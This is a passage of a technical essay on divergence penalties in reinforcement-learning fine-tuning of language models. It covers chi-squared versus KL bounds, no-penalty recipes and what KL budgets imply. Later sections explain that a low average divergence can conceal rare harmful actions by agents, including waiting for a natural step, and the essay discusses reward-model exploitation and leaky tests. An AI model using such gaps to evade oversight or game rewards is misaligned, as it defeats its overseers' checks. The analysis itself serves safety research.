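A chi-squared penalty is far larger than a KL penalty when a policy makes a very rare response common, because chi-squared divergence depends on the square of the probability ratio, while KL divergence depends on its logarithm. For the policy in the last row of the heavy-tail table, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

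*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot planning with learned rewards, credits Huang and colleagues with showing that chi-squared regularization gives guarantees that KL regularization cannot. A short argument shows why. The average error under the policy minus the average error under the reference equals the reference's average of (π/π_ref − 1) · error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

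increase in average error ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation of the error under the reference)

If the proxy's errors have finite variance, a small chi-squared divergence limits how much of the gain in proxy reward can be error, even when the errors are heavy-tailed. A small KL divergence does so only if the tails are thin.

The optimal policy also has a different form. With a coefficient β on the chi-squared divergence, it is

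π(y) = π_ref(y) · max( 0, (r(y) − τ)/(2β) )

where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. In the four-response example with the flawed score for D, a chi-squared coefficient of 0.055 gives C a probability of 0.82 and D 0.18. The proxy reward is 2.18 and the gold reward 1.64. The KL-tilted policy with the same proxy reward has a gold reward of only 0.97.

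The example favours chi-squared because the overrated response is also the rarest. If the reward model overrated a common response, a penalty on large probability ratios would do less to keep the policy from favouring it. The guarantee has the same limitation, since it depends on how large the reward model's errors are on the reference's own responses.

According to Kwa and colleagues, Laidlaw and colleagues showed that a KL penalty on action probabilities can be ineffective and proposed instead penalizing changes in how often the policy visits each state. Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL penalty on visit frequencies has the same weakness against heavy tails, so the choice of divergence matters as well as what it compares.

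### Correcting the reward instead

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that a KL penalty limits the damage a proxy can do but does not correct the proxy's errors. It can also suppress useful improvements, because it penalizes movement away from the reference whether or not the reward is accurate there. Both problems occur in the four-response example with the flawed reward, where even the best β gives D a probability of 0.23 and also limits the probability of C.

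The most direct repair is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold reward rises by b · d · ln k. The gain can't continue indefinitely, because the formula would put the peak k times further away however large k became. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short.

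Wang, Liu and Blanchet instead keep the reward model and allow for its errors. They consider every reward function whose scores for a prompt differ from the proxy's by at most δ in total. A policy's regret under one of these functions is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that function. Their method chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. When δ is small, this policy almost always gives the response the proxy scores highest. As δ grows, the policy spreads probability first to responses that score nearly as high, and eventually over all responses equally.

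The reference has no role in this exact solution, so a very large δ would lead to random text. In practice, the method starts from a trained model and adds a bonus to the proxy reward of sampled responses, favouring those with high scores and low probability. It has no explicit KL penalty but still uses the KL divergence to set δ, which increases as the policy moves away from the reference. The entropy inequality from earlier justifies this, since for any positive λ

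average size of the error under π ≤ [ KL(π, π_ref) + ln( average of exp(λ · |error|) under π_ref ) ] / λ

The bound allows larger errors at larger divergences. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the second term is infinite, so here too KL is a reliable guide to the error only when extreme errors are rare enough.

In the experiments, the method, which minimizes the worst-case regret, reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more conventional robust method, which maximizes the worst-case reward, reached only 0.79. These are the highest values during training, so reaching them in practice would still require a gold measure to decide when to stop.

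## Training with the penalty switched off

A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, and since 2025 many recipes that use such programs have set β to zero. The theoretical optimum then depends on reward alone. Training stops well short of that optimum because it runs for a limited number of steps and learns only from responses the policy already produces.

### Recipes with no penalty

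Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, two open systems for training models to reason, both dropped the KL penalty in 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero found that plain PPO without a KL term was sufficient. DAPO argued that the penalty was unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

Lambert lists more recent examples. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes for its Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Without a reference, the trainer does not have to keep a second model in memory or run it on every response.

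In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. Lambert, a member of the team, reports that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe uses β = 0. He gives no figures for either effect.

Response length may explain part of the lost reward. An agent's response could run to 65,536 tokens. With a divergence of only 0.001 nats per token, a response that long would diverge by about 66 nats in total, and a summed penalty with β = 0.01 would cancel about two-thirds of a reward of 1.

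Ivison and colleagues stabilized training in other ways. Their runs often collapsed after 300 steps, so they computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, sampled larger groups of responses to each task, and made the simulated computers more reliable. They found that reducing noise from the simulated computers could be enough to let a run train smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of collapsing at 300. They also evaluated the model every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint, a form of early stopping.

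With no penalty, the quality of the tests matters more, and many of the original ones in this project were poor. A language model reviewed the first 14,601 tasks and flagged 76.4 percent for tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and another 10.9 percent for leaking the answer. The team then used the same model to repair the tasks. On the Terminal-Bench Lite benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 49.4 percent before training, 59.8 percent after training on the original tasks, and 65.6 percent after training on the repaired tasks instead.

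### Where a penalty still helps

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse when training models to reason about space from video. A coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. The paper suggests that this may be specific to the type of problem.

Such a small coefficient may have worked by affecting the path of training, since it can hardly have changed the optimum. With a 0/1 reward, an ordinary summed penalty and β = 0.0001, the optimal policy's log-odds of success are 10,000 higher than the reference policy's, so it would almost never fail. During training, though, the penalty supplies the only gradient when every response in a GRPO group earns the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero. Common optimizers also rescale each gradient by the recent size of gradients, so a weak but persistent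 gradient can have a noticeable effect.

DeepSeek-V3.2 used different penalty strengths in different domains. It reported that a weak penalty, or none, could improve results in mathematics, while the best strength varied across other domains. This fits the theory, in which each prompt has its own objective and each domain can have its own temperature. A trainer could then penalize divergence when a learned model scores the responses but not when a program checks them. But in practice all domains share one network, so unpenalized updates on mathematics can also change the policy's responses in other domains.

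### Why the policy does not become a pure maximizer

Stopping after a finite number of steps can have the same effect as a penalty. In the idealized natural-gradient training described earlier, a step of size η multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) before rescaling. After N steps, the policy is the optimum for a coefficient of 1/(ηN). With η = 0.01, a run that stops after 500 steps reaches the β = 0.2 optimum without a penalty.

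Clipping further slows changes to the policy. If a token's probability can rise by at most 20 percent per round of sampling, the token needs about 38 rounds to become a thousand times more likely, but a run can have several hundred rounds.

Exploration is a tighter limit. A pure maximizer would solve every task that has a solution, however rarely the original model finds it. But a solution that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts appears in only about 3 percent of groups of 32 responses. If no response in a group succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Ivison and colleagues found that roughly 40 percent of their groups had no success. Their runs used eight groups of 32 responses per step for 500 steps. At most 4,000 groups therefore contributed to training, fewer than a third of the number of tasks in the dataset.

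Progress also slows on tasks where the policy almost always succeeds. At a success rate of 99 percent, 72 percent of groups of 32 attempts contain no failures and therefore give no gradient.

Lambert shows a run without the penalty that is consistent with these limits. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained with GRPO for about a million episodes. Its reward kept rising, while its divergence from the original model rose at first and then fluctuated.

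### RL's Razor

Many policies can solve the same task, and training on the policy's own responses (on-policy training) affects which one it reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy training favours solutions with a small KL divergence from the starting model, and that this is why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a 0/1 reward and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning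 left earlier abilities nearly unchanged as the new skill improved, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially.

Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that could explain the result. It trains on the policy's own responses, and it makes incorrect responses less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods on the chemistry questions, one for each combination of these features. The method that sampled from the policy and trained only on correct responses behaved like GRPO. The method that used both correct and incorrect responses from an outside source behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether training used incorrect ones.

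The team also studied the link between forgetting and divergence in a small image classifier, which they could train to convergence. Its new task was to classify digits as even or odd, and any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy at recognizing clothing, which the network had learned earlier. A quadratic function of the divergence on the digit task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting for both training methods, compared with 71 percent in the language-model experiments.

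Measures of how far the network's weights or internal activations had moved explained at most 58 percent of the variation in forgetting in the classifier. When supervised training used labels chosen to minimize divergence from the original classifier, the classifier forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that the learned distribution, not the training algorithm itself, determined forgetting in that experiment.

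*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relation. GRPO also had smaller divergences and less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning there, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27 percent of the variation. The paper estimated each divergence from 100 examples, so measurement noise may partly explain the weaker relation.

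In *RL's Razor*, the divergence that best predicted forgetting averages over the original model's responses, while the one β penalizes averages over the trained policy's. The penalized divergence predicted forgetting almost as well in the classifier, with an R² of 0.93, but the two can behave very differently. In the earlier prime-number example, if the policy keeps the original odds between the two correct answers, raising its success rate from 99 to 99.99 percent increases the penalized divergence from 2.22 to 2.30 nats and the reversed one from 3.82 to 7.96. If forgetting followed the reversed divergence, it would continue long after the policy had learned the task.

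Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger divergence on a new task disrupts old abilities, or whether the relation holds for the largest models. They also did not study training on slightly outdated samples, which many large systems use.

### Which correct strategies survive

Shenfeld and colleagues also present a theorem that policy gradient converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting point. If the policy can represent any distribution, this is the original model conditioned on success, which is also the limit of the penalized optimum as β tends to zero. They describe training as alternating between selecting successful responses and fitting the policy to them. If the fit is perfect, one round reaches the limit. Ordinary gradient ascent takes a small step each time and can end at a different policy.

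Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, state that without a penalty, the policy collapses to the valid strategies with the largest initial probability. This agrees with the earlier prime-number example, in which ordinary gradient ascent favoured 23 over 29 although both were correct. If R is the success rate, the log-odds of 23 over 29 grow at the rate

[ π(23) − π(29) ] · (1 − R)

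The rate at which each answer's logit changes also contains the factor 1 − R. The sum of this factor over all of training must be infinite, because otherwise the logits would remain finite and the policy would never approach certain success. The difference π(23) − π(29) starts at 0.08 and only grows, so the log-odds of 23 over 29 grow without limit. In the end, the policy always answers 23. It would keep giving both correct answers only if they had started with equal probability.

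Cheng and colleagues study a positive penalty coefficient, β, as it tends to zero. They model a policy that first selects a reasoning strategy and then produces an answer, and prove that training converges at every positive β. As β approaches zero, the trained policy on a training prompt approaches the original model conditioned on a valid strategy, so less likely valid strategies keep some probability.

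The order of the limits matters because the proof assumes that training converges at each β before β is lowered. With a very small β, convergence may take far longer than any real run. Over a few hundred steps, a coefficient of 0.0001 could concentrate the policy on the most likely strategy nearly as much as having no penalty would.

Keeping the original odds on training prompts also does not prevent forgetting on other prompts. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, a change in strategy spreads to a new prompt according to how similar its features are to those of the training prompts. As β vanishes, only the strategies with the most support from training survive there. If a valid strategy always gives the right answer, the new success rate is

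(original probability of strategies both favoured and valid) / (original probability of favoured strategies)

Suppose the original model approaches a new problem with algebra 30 percent of the time, search 20 percent and geometry 50 percent. Training that favours algebra and search raises them to 60 and 40 percent and eliminates geometry. If both search and geometry solve the problem, the success rate falls from 70 to 40 percent. If only geometry solves it, the rate falls from 50 percent to zero. The proof assumes that the training prompts have unrelated features, which is not true of real prompts, but it shows how a policy could preserve much of the original distribution and still lose an ability.

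Cheng and colleagues also observed forgetting. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.3 to 33.1 percent. Its instruction-following score fell from 66.2 to 59.6 percent, and its tool-use score fell from 30.9 to 22.7 percent. Supervised fine-tuning lowered these scores more, to 22.0 and 4.1 percent. The fine-tuned model also scored zero on two other tests, which suggests that it sometimes failed to answer in the required format and may not have lost the underlying knowledge.

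The trained model also used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 before training. Invalid strategies disappear in both theoretical limits, so this decrease does not show whether the most likely valid strategy displaced the others. A further 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from 16 responses by the original model. These strategies need not be new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 samples 44 percent of the time.

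### Staying close to the sampling policy

Recent recipes have replaced the KL penalty with limits on how far the policy can differ from the model that generated the samples. Large systems use separate programs to generate responses and train the model, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities. The samples may also come from an older version of the policy. Lambert says that for agents with long conversations, this mismatch is now a bigger problem than drift from the initial model. In the terminal-agent project, instability was absent when the model took fewer than five turns in a conversation and increased when it took more than 10.

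Ivison and colleagues used DPPO, a method that drops a sampled token from the update when the two models' probabilities for it differ by too much. The limit in this project was an absolute difference of 0.1. PPO's clipping depends on the ratio of the probabilities instead. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, far outside PPO's usual range, but the difference is only 0.002. If it falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the ratio of 0.84 is within a 20 percent range, but the difference of 0.15 exceeds DPPO's limit.

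DPPO allows large relative changes to rare tokens, whose ratios are noisy, but restricts smaller relative changes that move a lot of probability. In early experiments, Ivison and colleagues found it more stable than GRPO. Lambert describes similar methods in GLM-5, which uses IcePop, and in Kimi, which accepts only tokens whose log-ratio lies within a set interval.

None of these methods keeps the policy near the original model, because the sampling policy changes during training. A token's probability could rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in nine steps of 0.1 without exceeding DPPO's limit if the system refreshed the sampling policy after each step. This resembles resetting the reference at every update.

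If the sampling and training models agreed exactly, the limit would never apply, and the policy could move any distance from its starting point. These methods make updates more reliable, but keeping the original model's behaviour depends on the other features of training or on a separate penalty.

### Relaxing the penalty on critical tokens

A trainer can weaken the penalty where the policy most needs to change instead of removing it everywhere. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied this approach in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, using an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model that learned to add numbers by writing out each step. They first trained it on numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition.

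The model's mistakes were concentrated on a few tokens, where it tended to treat the longer number as if it had the familiar length. An error there almost always made the final answer wrong. The original model was also less certain about these critical tokens than about the rest of its output. Vassoyan and colleagues used that uncertainty to reduce the penalty, multiplying each token's log-ratio by

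( 1 − H/H_max )^a

where H is the entropy of the original model's next-token distribution, H_max is the highest possible entropy and a is a constant. The expression in brackets measures certainty, from 0 for a uniform distribution to 1 when one token has all the probability. The effective coefficient at each position is β times this weight.

Certainty was on average 0.13 lower on critical tokens than elsewhere. If certainty elsewhere was close to 1, setting a = 10 would reduce the penalty on a critical token to about a quarter of its usual size and leave it almost unchanged on other tokens. The modified penalty gave much better accuracy than the ordinary one. With the ordinary penalty, the probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens often rose and then fell back to its initial level.

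The experiment used a very small model and a task with rigidly formatted steps. In ordinary text, the original model can be uncertain because several wordings are equally good, so this method would also relax the penalty on tokens that do not affect the reward. If the original model is confidently wrong, the full penalty remains on the token that needs to change, a problem Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge.

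The reward also has to be reliable at the tokens where the penalty is relaxed. In the majority-vote experiments by Ye and colleagues, the policy collapsed to giving the same final answer to nearly every problem. If the original model had been uncertain about those answers, a penalty weighted by that model's certainty would have penalized the collapse even less.

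## Which divergences leave a policy close to its reference

A policy can be close to its reference in several ways: its responses may mostly follow the same distribution, each response may be one the reference could plausibly have written, or most tokens may be unchanged. Developers often take a low KL divergence as a sign that training has changed little. A very small KL divergence does limit some of these differences, but we can infer little about them from the values reported for trained language models.

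### Tests of closeness

Total variation measures how far two distributions over responses differ:

TV = ½ · Σ | π(y) − π_ref(y) |

Total variation (TV) ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no response in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of responses. If a judge sees one response, drawn from either model with equal chance, and guesses which model wrote it, the best possible judge is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. In the earlier two-response example, the policy that answers A 90 percent of the time has a total variation of 0.4 from the reference, so the best judge is right 70 percent of the time.

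A plausibility test compares the log-probability the reference assigns to a single response from the policy with those it assigns to its own responses to the same prompt. If the log-probability of the policy's response is well below the range for the reference's own, the reference would almost never have written anything like it.

To test how many tokens have changed, run both models over the same text and compare their next-token distributions at every position.

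These tests can disagree. Suppose a policy always gives the same ordinary 100-token response, which has probability e⁻⁵⁰ under the reference. The response is plausible, but the total variation is almost 1 and the KL divergence is 50 nats. A second policy samples from the reference 99 percent of the time and otherwise writes a fixed string of gibberish that has probability e⁻⁵⁰⁰ under the reference. Its total variation is 0.01 and its KL divergence is only 4.9 nats, although the reference would almost never produce the gibberish. A third policy always starts with a word that the reference uses 4 percent of the time, then samples every later token from the reference's distribution. Its KL divergence is 3.2 nats, but its total variation is 0.96.

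### From nats to total variation

Two standard inequalities limit the total variation at a given KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality is the tighter one below about 1.6 nats:

TV ≤ √( KL/2 )

Above 2 nats, it allows values greater than 1 and so gives no information. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 1 at every finite divergence:

TV ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL) )

Its proof is short. Adding up the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each response gives 1 − TV, and adding up the larger gives 1 + TV. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

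( Σ √( π(y) · π_ref(y) ) )² ≤ (1 − TV) · (1 + TV) = 1 − TV²

The sum on the left is the policy's average of √(π_ref/π). The logarithm of this average is at least the average of the logarithms, which is −KL/2. The left-hand side is therefore at least e^(−KL), and rearranging gives the inequality.

| Divergence (nats) | Pinsker limit on TV | Bretagnolle–Huber limit on TV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
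| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 6 | none | 0.999 |
| 10 | none | 0.99998 |

At 0.01 nats, even a perfect judge could correctly identify whether a response came from the policy or the reference at most 54 percent of the time. At 6 nats, the two could have almost nothing in common, but they need not differ that much. The policy that occasionally produces gibberish has a divergence of nearly 5 nats and a total variation of 0.01.

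### How far a rare event can grow

Developers may care less about the whole distribution than about one kind of response, such as instructions for a crime. Let the reference produce such a response with probability p and the policy with probability q. Merging all responses into two groups, those of this kind and the rest, cannot increase the KL divergence. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, and it gives

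q · ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) · ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) ≤ KL

For a given budget, the largest q that satisfies this is the highest probability the event can reach.

| Reference probability | 1 nat | 6 nats | 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.36 | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.16 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ (about 2 × 10⁻²²) | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

An event, like a single response, can become certain once the KL budget reaches ln(1/p), where p is its probability under the reference. For an event with probability e⁻¹⁰, that is 10 nats. With the same 10 nats, the probability of a one-in-a-billion event can rise to about one half. Even with 1 nat, it can rise to 6 percent, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio.

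With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy could completely stop doing something that the reference does 99.995 percent of the time. Avoiding something that the reference does half the time takes only 0.69 nats.

These are worst cases, because a tilted policy makes an event more likely only if the event earns more reward than the alternatives. But a reported divergence is usually an average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could come from 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, a change that a test on ordinary prompts could easily miss.

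### Budgets in early experiments

For 24-token continuations, Ziegler and colleagues used a KL target of 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 nats, or 0.25 nats per token, for vivid description. At 10 nats, a typical continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference, although the geometric mean ratio per token is only about 1.5.

The sampled text still reads like ordinary fiction. In one scene, where characters approach a police officer's desk, all three published continuations from the cheerful policy mention a smile, while none of the three from the original model does. If the original model mentioned a smile in one continuation out of twenty, always mentioning one would require a divergence of only 3 nats. A budget of 10 nats can therefore allow an obvious change of style while leaving each response plausible. When the team allowed larger divergences, the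 policy gained more reward but its text became less natural.

A change in behaviour puts a lower limit on the divergence. In their summarization models, the share of news summaries that began with the article's first three words rose from 10.4 percent to 77.6 percent. By the data-processing inequality, that change requires a divergence of at least 1.25 nats. The actual divergence was probably much larger, because the trained model copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time.

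Gao and colleagues tested a best-of-60,000 policy with about the same divergence as the cheerful policy, but its probabilities are bounded much more tightly. Because it selects from the reference's own samples, it cannot make any response more than 60,000 times as likely as it was under the reference. An event with a probability of one in a billion can therefore rise to at most 6 in 100,000, whereas an arbitrary policy at 10 nats could raise it to 52 percent. The total variation could still be as high as 0.9998, because best-of-60,000 almost always returns a response from the top few ten-thousandths of the reference's distribution, ranked by reward.

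Reinforcement learning has no such cap on the probability ratio. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the policy's KL divergence from its reference grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reached 10 nats after 500 steps would reach about 40 after 1,000. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

### Which tokens change in reasoning models

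Recent studies of reasoning models often count how many token positions have changed. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. One used the DAPO recipe, which has no KL penalty, and the other, SimpleRL, was more tightly constrained. On each trained model's own solutions to competition problems, its next-token distribution was almost identical to the original model's at more than 83 percent of positions for DAPO and more than 98 percent for SimpleRL.

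The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, because the recipes also differ in clipping. When a smaller model was trained with DAPO, the tighter of two clipping limits also concentrated the changes on fewer positions. But the DAPO result shows that training without a penalty can leave most token distributions nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning altered far more of them. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found lower KL divergences after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

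These shares cannot be converted into nats of KL divergence. *Sparse but Critical* uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two, and never exceeds 0.69 nats. If the policy always chooses a token that the reference chooses one time in a million, that position adds 13.8 nats to the KL divergence but at most 0.69 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The main results also leave out unlikely tokens, as the models' sampling settings do.

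Where the distributions differed substantially, the trained model's most likely token was among the original model's top three more than 80 percent of the time for DAPO and more than 90 percent for SimpleRL. By this measure, most individual changes favoured tokens that were already plausible under the reference.

The team then tested how much these changes mattered by swapping tokens between models during generation. In the table, "added" means the original model wrote the response except for some tokens from the trained model, and "removed" means the reverse. The counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

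| Swap on AIME 2024 | Tokens swapped per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL tokens added | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2 | over 25 |
| SimpleRL tokens removed | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
| DAPO tokens added | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2 | over 44 |
| DAPO tokens removed | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8 | under 8.5 |

A small share of tokens accounted for essentially all of the gain in accuracy. Most of the original model's substitutes were reasonable wordings, but swapping in enough of them still ruined the solution. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the gain did not depend on a single decision.

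### Few changed tokens, many nats

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a similar experiment from which we can calculate a minimum divergence. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, then generated responses with the original model while comparing the two models' top-ranked next tokens. Where these differed, they inserted the trained model's token. They sampled all the other tokens from the original model.

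This combination raised accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0 to 18.4 percent, compared with 19.3 percent for the trained model. It inserted a token at about 4 percent of positions, or about 249 times in an average response of 6,217 tokens. An inserted token is never the original model's first choice, so its probability under that model is at most one half. Each insertion therefore adds at least ln 2 nats, and the total divergence from the original model is at least 172 nats per response.

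The original model wrote 96 percent of the text, so the combined policy is close to it by the token test, but may be very far from it by the others. A budget of 172 nats puts almost no limit on total variation, and is enough to make certain a response that the original model would give with probability e⁻¹⁷². The inserted tokens also affected the text that followed, because the original model continued from each of them. The responses were almost twice as long as the original model's usual 3,248 tokens.

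The minimum applies only to the combined policy, which inserts the trained model's most probable token every time. The trained model itself may have a smaller divergence, because it does not always choose that token. The difference over which token is most probable can also be slight, such as 51 percent against 49.

At the other extreme, a change of a few nats can greatly improve accuracy. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* that reinforcement learning changed the next-token distribution most at the first two positions. It raised the probability of opening with a period, a blank line and "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo-3-7B, and the probability of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. These shifts alone require at least 0.68 and 1.20 nats of KL divergence, respectively.

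The team also made the original models start every answer with these openings, then generate the rest as usual, without changing their weights. Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42 to 78 percent for Olmo, slightly above the 75 percent of its trained counterpart, and from 72 to 87 percent for Qwen. If the opening's probability is similar for every problem, always using it produces a divergence of ln(1/0.14), or 2.0 nats, for Olmo and 3.2 nats for Qwen.

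| Policy | Tokens per response | Nats per response | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: vivid description | 24 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues: cheerful text | 24 | 10 | 0.42 |
| Wang, Dravid and colleagues: Olmo with a fixed opening | 6,700 | 2.0 | 0.0003 |
| Zhang and colleagues: original model with inserted tokens | 6,217 | at least 172 | at least 0.028 |

Neither divergence per response nor divergence per token is enough on its own. The minimum divergence for Zhang and colleagues' combined policy is 17 times the cheerful policy's divergence when measured per response, but one-fifteenth of it when measured per token.

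### Long agent transcripts

Total and per-token divergence differ most for agents, whose transcripts can be very long. A divergence of 10 nats spread over 65,536 tokens is 0.00015 nats per token, far too little to notice at a typical position. At the cheerful policy's 0.42 nats per token, a transcript of the same length would accumulate about 27,000 nats.

An agent may need only one unusual action to do harm. Always taking an action that the reference would take with probability 10⁻⁹ requires 20.7 nats of KL divergence, or about 0.0003 per token over such a transcript. A limit of 0.001 nats per token would allow three such actions. Averaging over tokens hides the change because nearly all the other tokens can stay the same.

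A long transcript also gives a policy more opportunities to take a harmful action. Suppose the reference takes the action with probability one in 10,000 at each of 1,000 independent steps. Taking it at a chosen step every time requires a KL divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. But the policy can instead wait for a step where the action would be natural. The reference already takes the action at least once in 9.5 percent of transcripts, so taking it at least once in every transcript requires only 2.35 nats.

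A per-token divergence can also be misleading if it counts tokens the agent didn't write. File contents and command output come from the environment, so they add nothing to the divergence as long as both policies face the same environment. If an agent wrote only 5,000 tokens of a 65,536-token transcript, a divergence of 66 nats would be about 0.001 nats per transcript token but 0.013 nats per token the agent wrote.

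### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

The size of the divergence does not determine what kind of system training produces. Korbak and colleagues interpret training as a Bayesian update of the reference, with the reward as evidence, and this interpretation is exact for some rewards. For example, suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each response is acceptable, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. At β = 1, the tilted policy is the reference conditioned on the response being acceptable.

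Other rewards with the same ranking produce different updates. If two responses have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, conditioning multiplies the odds between them by 1.5. If the trainer uses the probabilities themselves as rewards with β = 0.01, training multiplies the odds by e³⁰, or about ten trillion. In Bayesian terms, lowering β from 1 to 0.01 is like counting the same observation a hundred times, and β = 0 corresponds to unlimited evidence.

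The reading matters to anyone who wants to use a language model to predict text. A model that predicts what people would write might still do so after an update, with training only selecting the circumstances for which it predicts their writing. Its responses would then be ones people might have written in those circumstances.

Korbak and colleagues conclude from a comparison of methods that KL-penalized training succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Maximizing reward without a divergence term can make text degenerate, while generative distributional control gets results comparable to KL-penalized training by fitting the model to a target distribution, without maximizing an expected reward. The argument is weaker for recent reasoning models, many of which perform well after training with no penalty.

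They also acknowledge that their account gave little help in choosing β and did not explain the square-root reward curve discussed earlier.

### Updating or maximizing

The formula for the tilted policy also describes an agent that seeks reward but departs from its habits only when the gain is large enough. Economists and neuroscientists use similar formulas for imperfect maximizers. The two descriptions give the same probability for any given response, so the formula alone is no reason to prefer either. Overwhelming evidence in one description corresponds to a negligible attachment to habit in the other.

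A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that the two descriptions suggest different behaviour on new prompts. Someone who concludes from one set of answers that their author is careful will expect care elsewhere too. An agent pursuing reward might be careful only where it expects carelessness to reduce its reward. But the formula applies separately to each prompt and does not determine how training on one affects another. Evidence for either description has to come from how trained models generalize.

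Work on openings found that "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's later training data. After this opening, the model's internal activations also became more like those it has when reading such traces. An opening like this therefore seems to act as evidence about the kind of document that follows, and reinforcement learning makes it more common.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested the role of training data directly by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens and retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint. Starting its responses with "Chicken" then gave 37.2 percent accuracy on the mathematics problems, compared with 2.4 percent when the data were unedited. The word had acquired its effect from the documents it appeared in, as the Bayesian reading predicts. The experiment explains what an opening does in the original model, but it does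 not prove that reinforcement learning changes the model only by updating such evidence.

### Small changes with large effects

The fixed openings raised Olmo's accuracy by 36 percentage points with a shift of about 2 nats, which supports the warning by Gao and colleagues about small, well-chosen changes.

Such an effect is compatible with the Bayesian reading. A small piece of evidence can greatly change a prediction if it separates two very different possibilities, and here the model already had a way of continuing after "Okay" that solved far more problems. The fixed opening also can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most 1/0.14, or about 7, so an outcome with a probability of one in a billion stays below 8 in a billion. At the same 2 nats, the data-processing limit alone would allow that probability to reach 11 percent.

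Where a change occurs matters as well as its size. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy from 38 percent to about 70 percent, while inserting it at the start of a later paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent.

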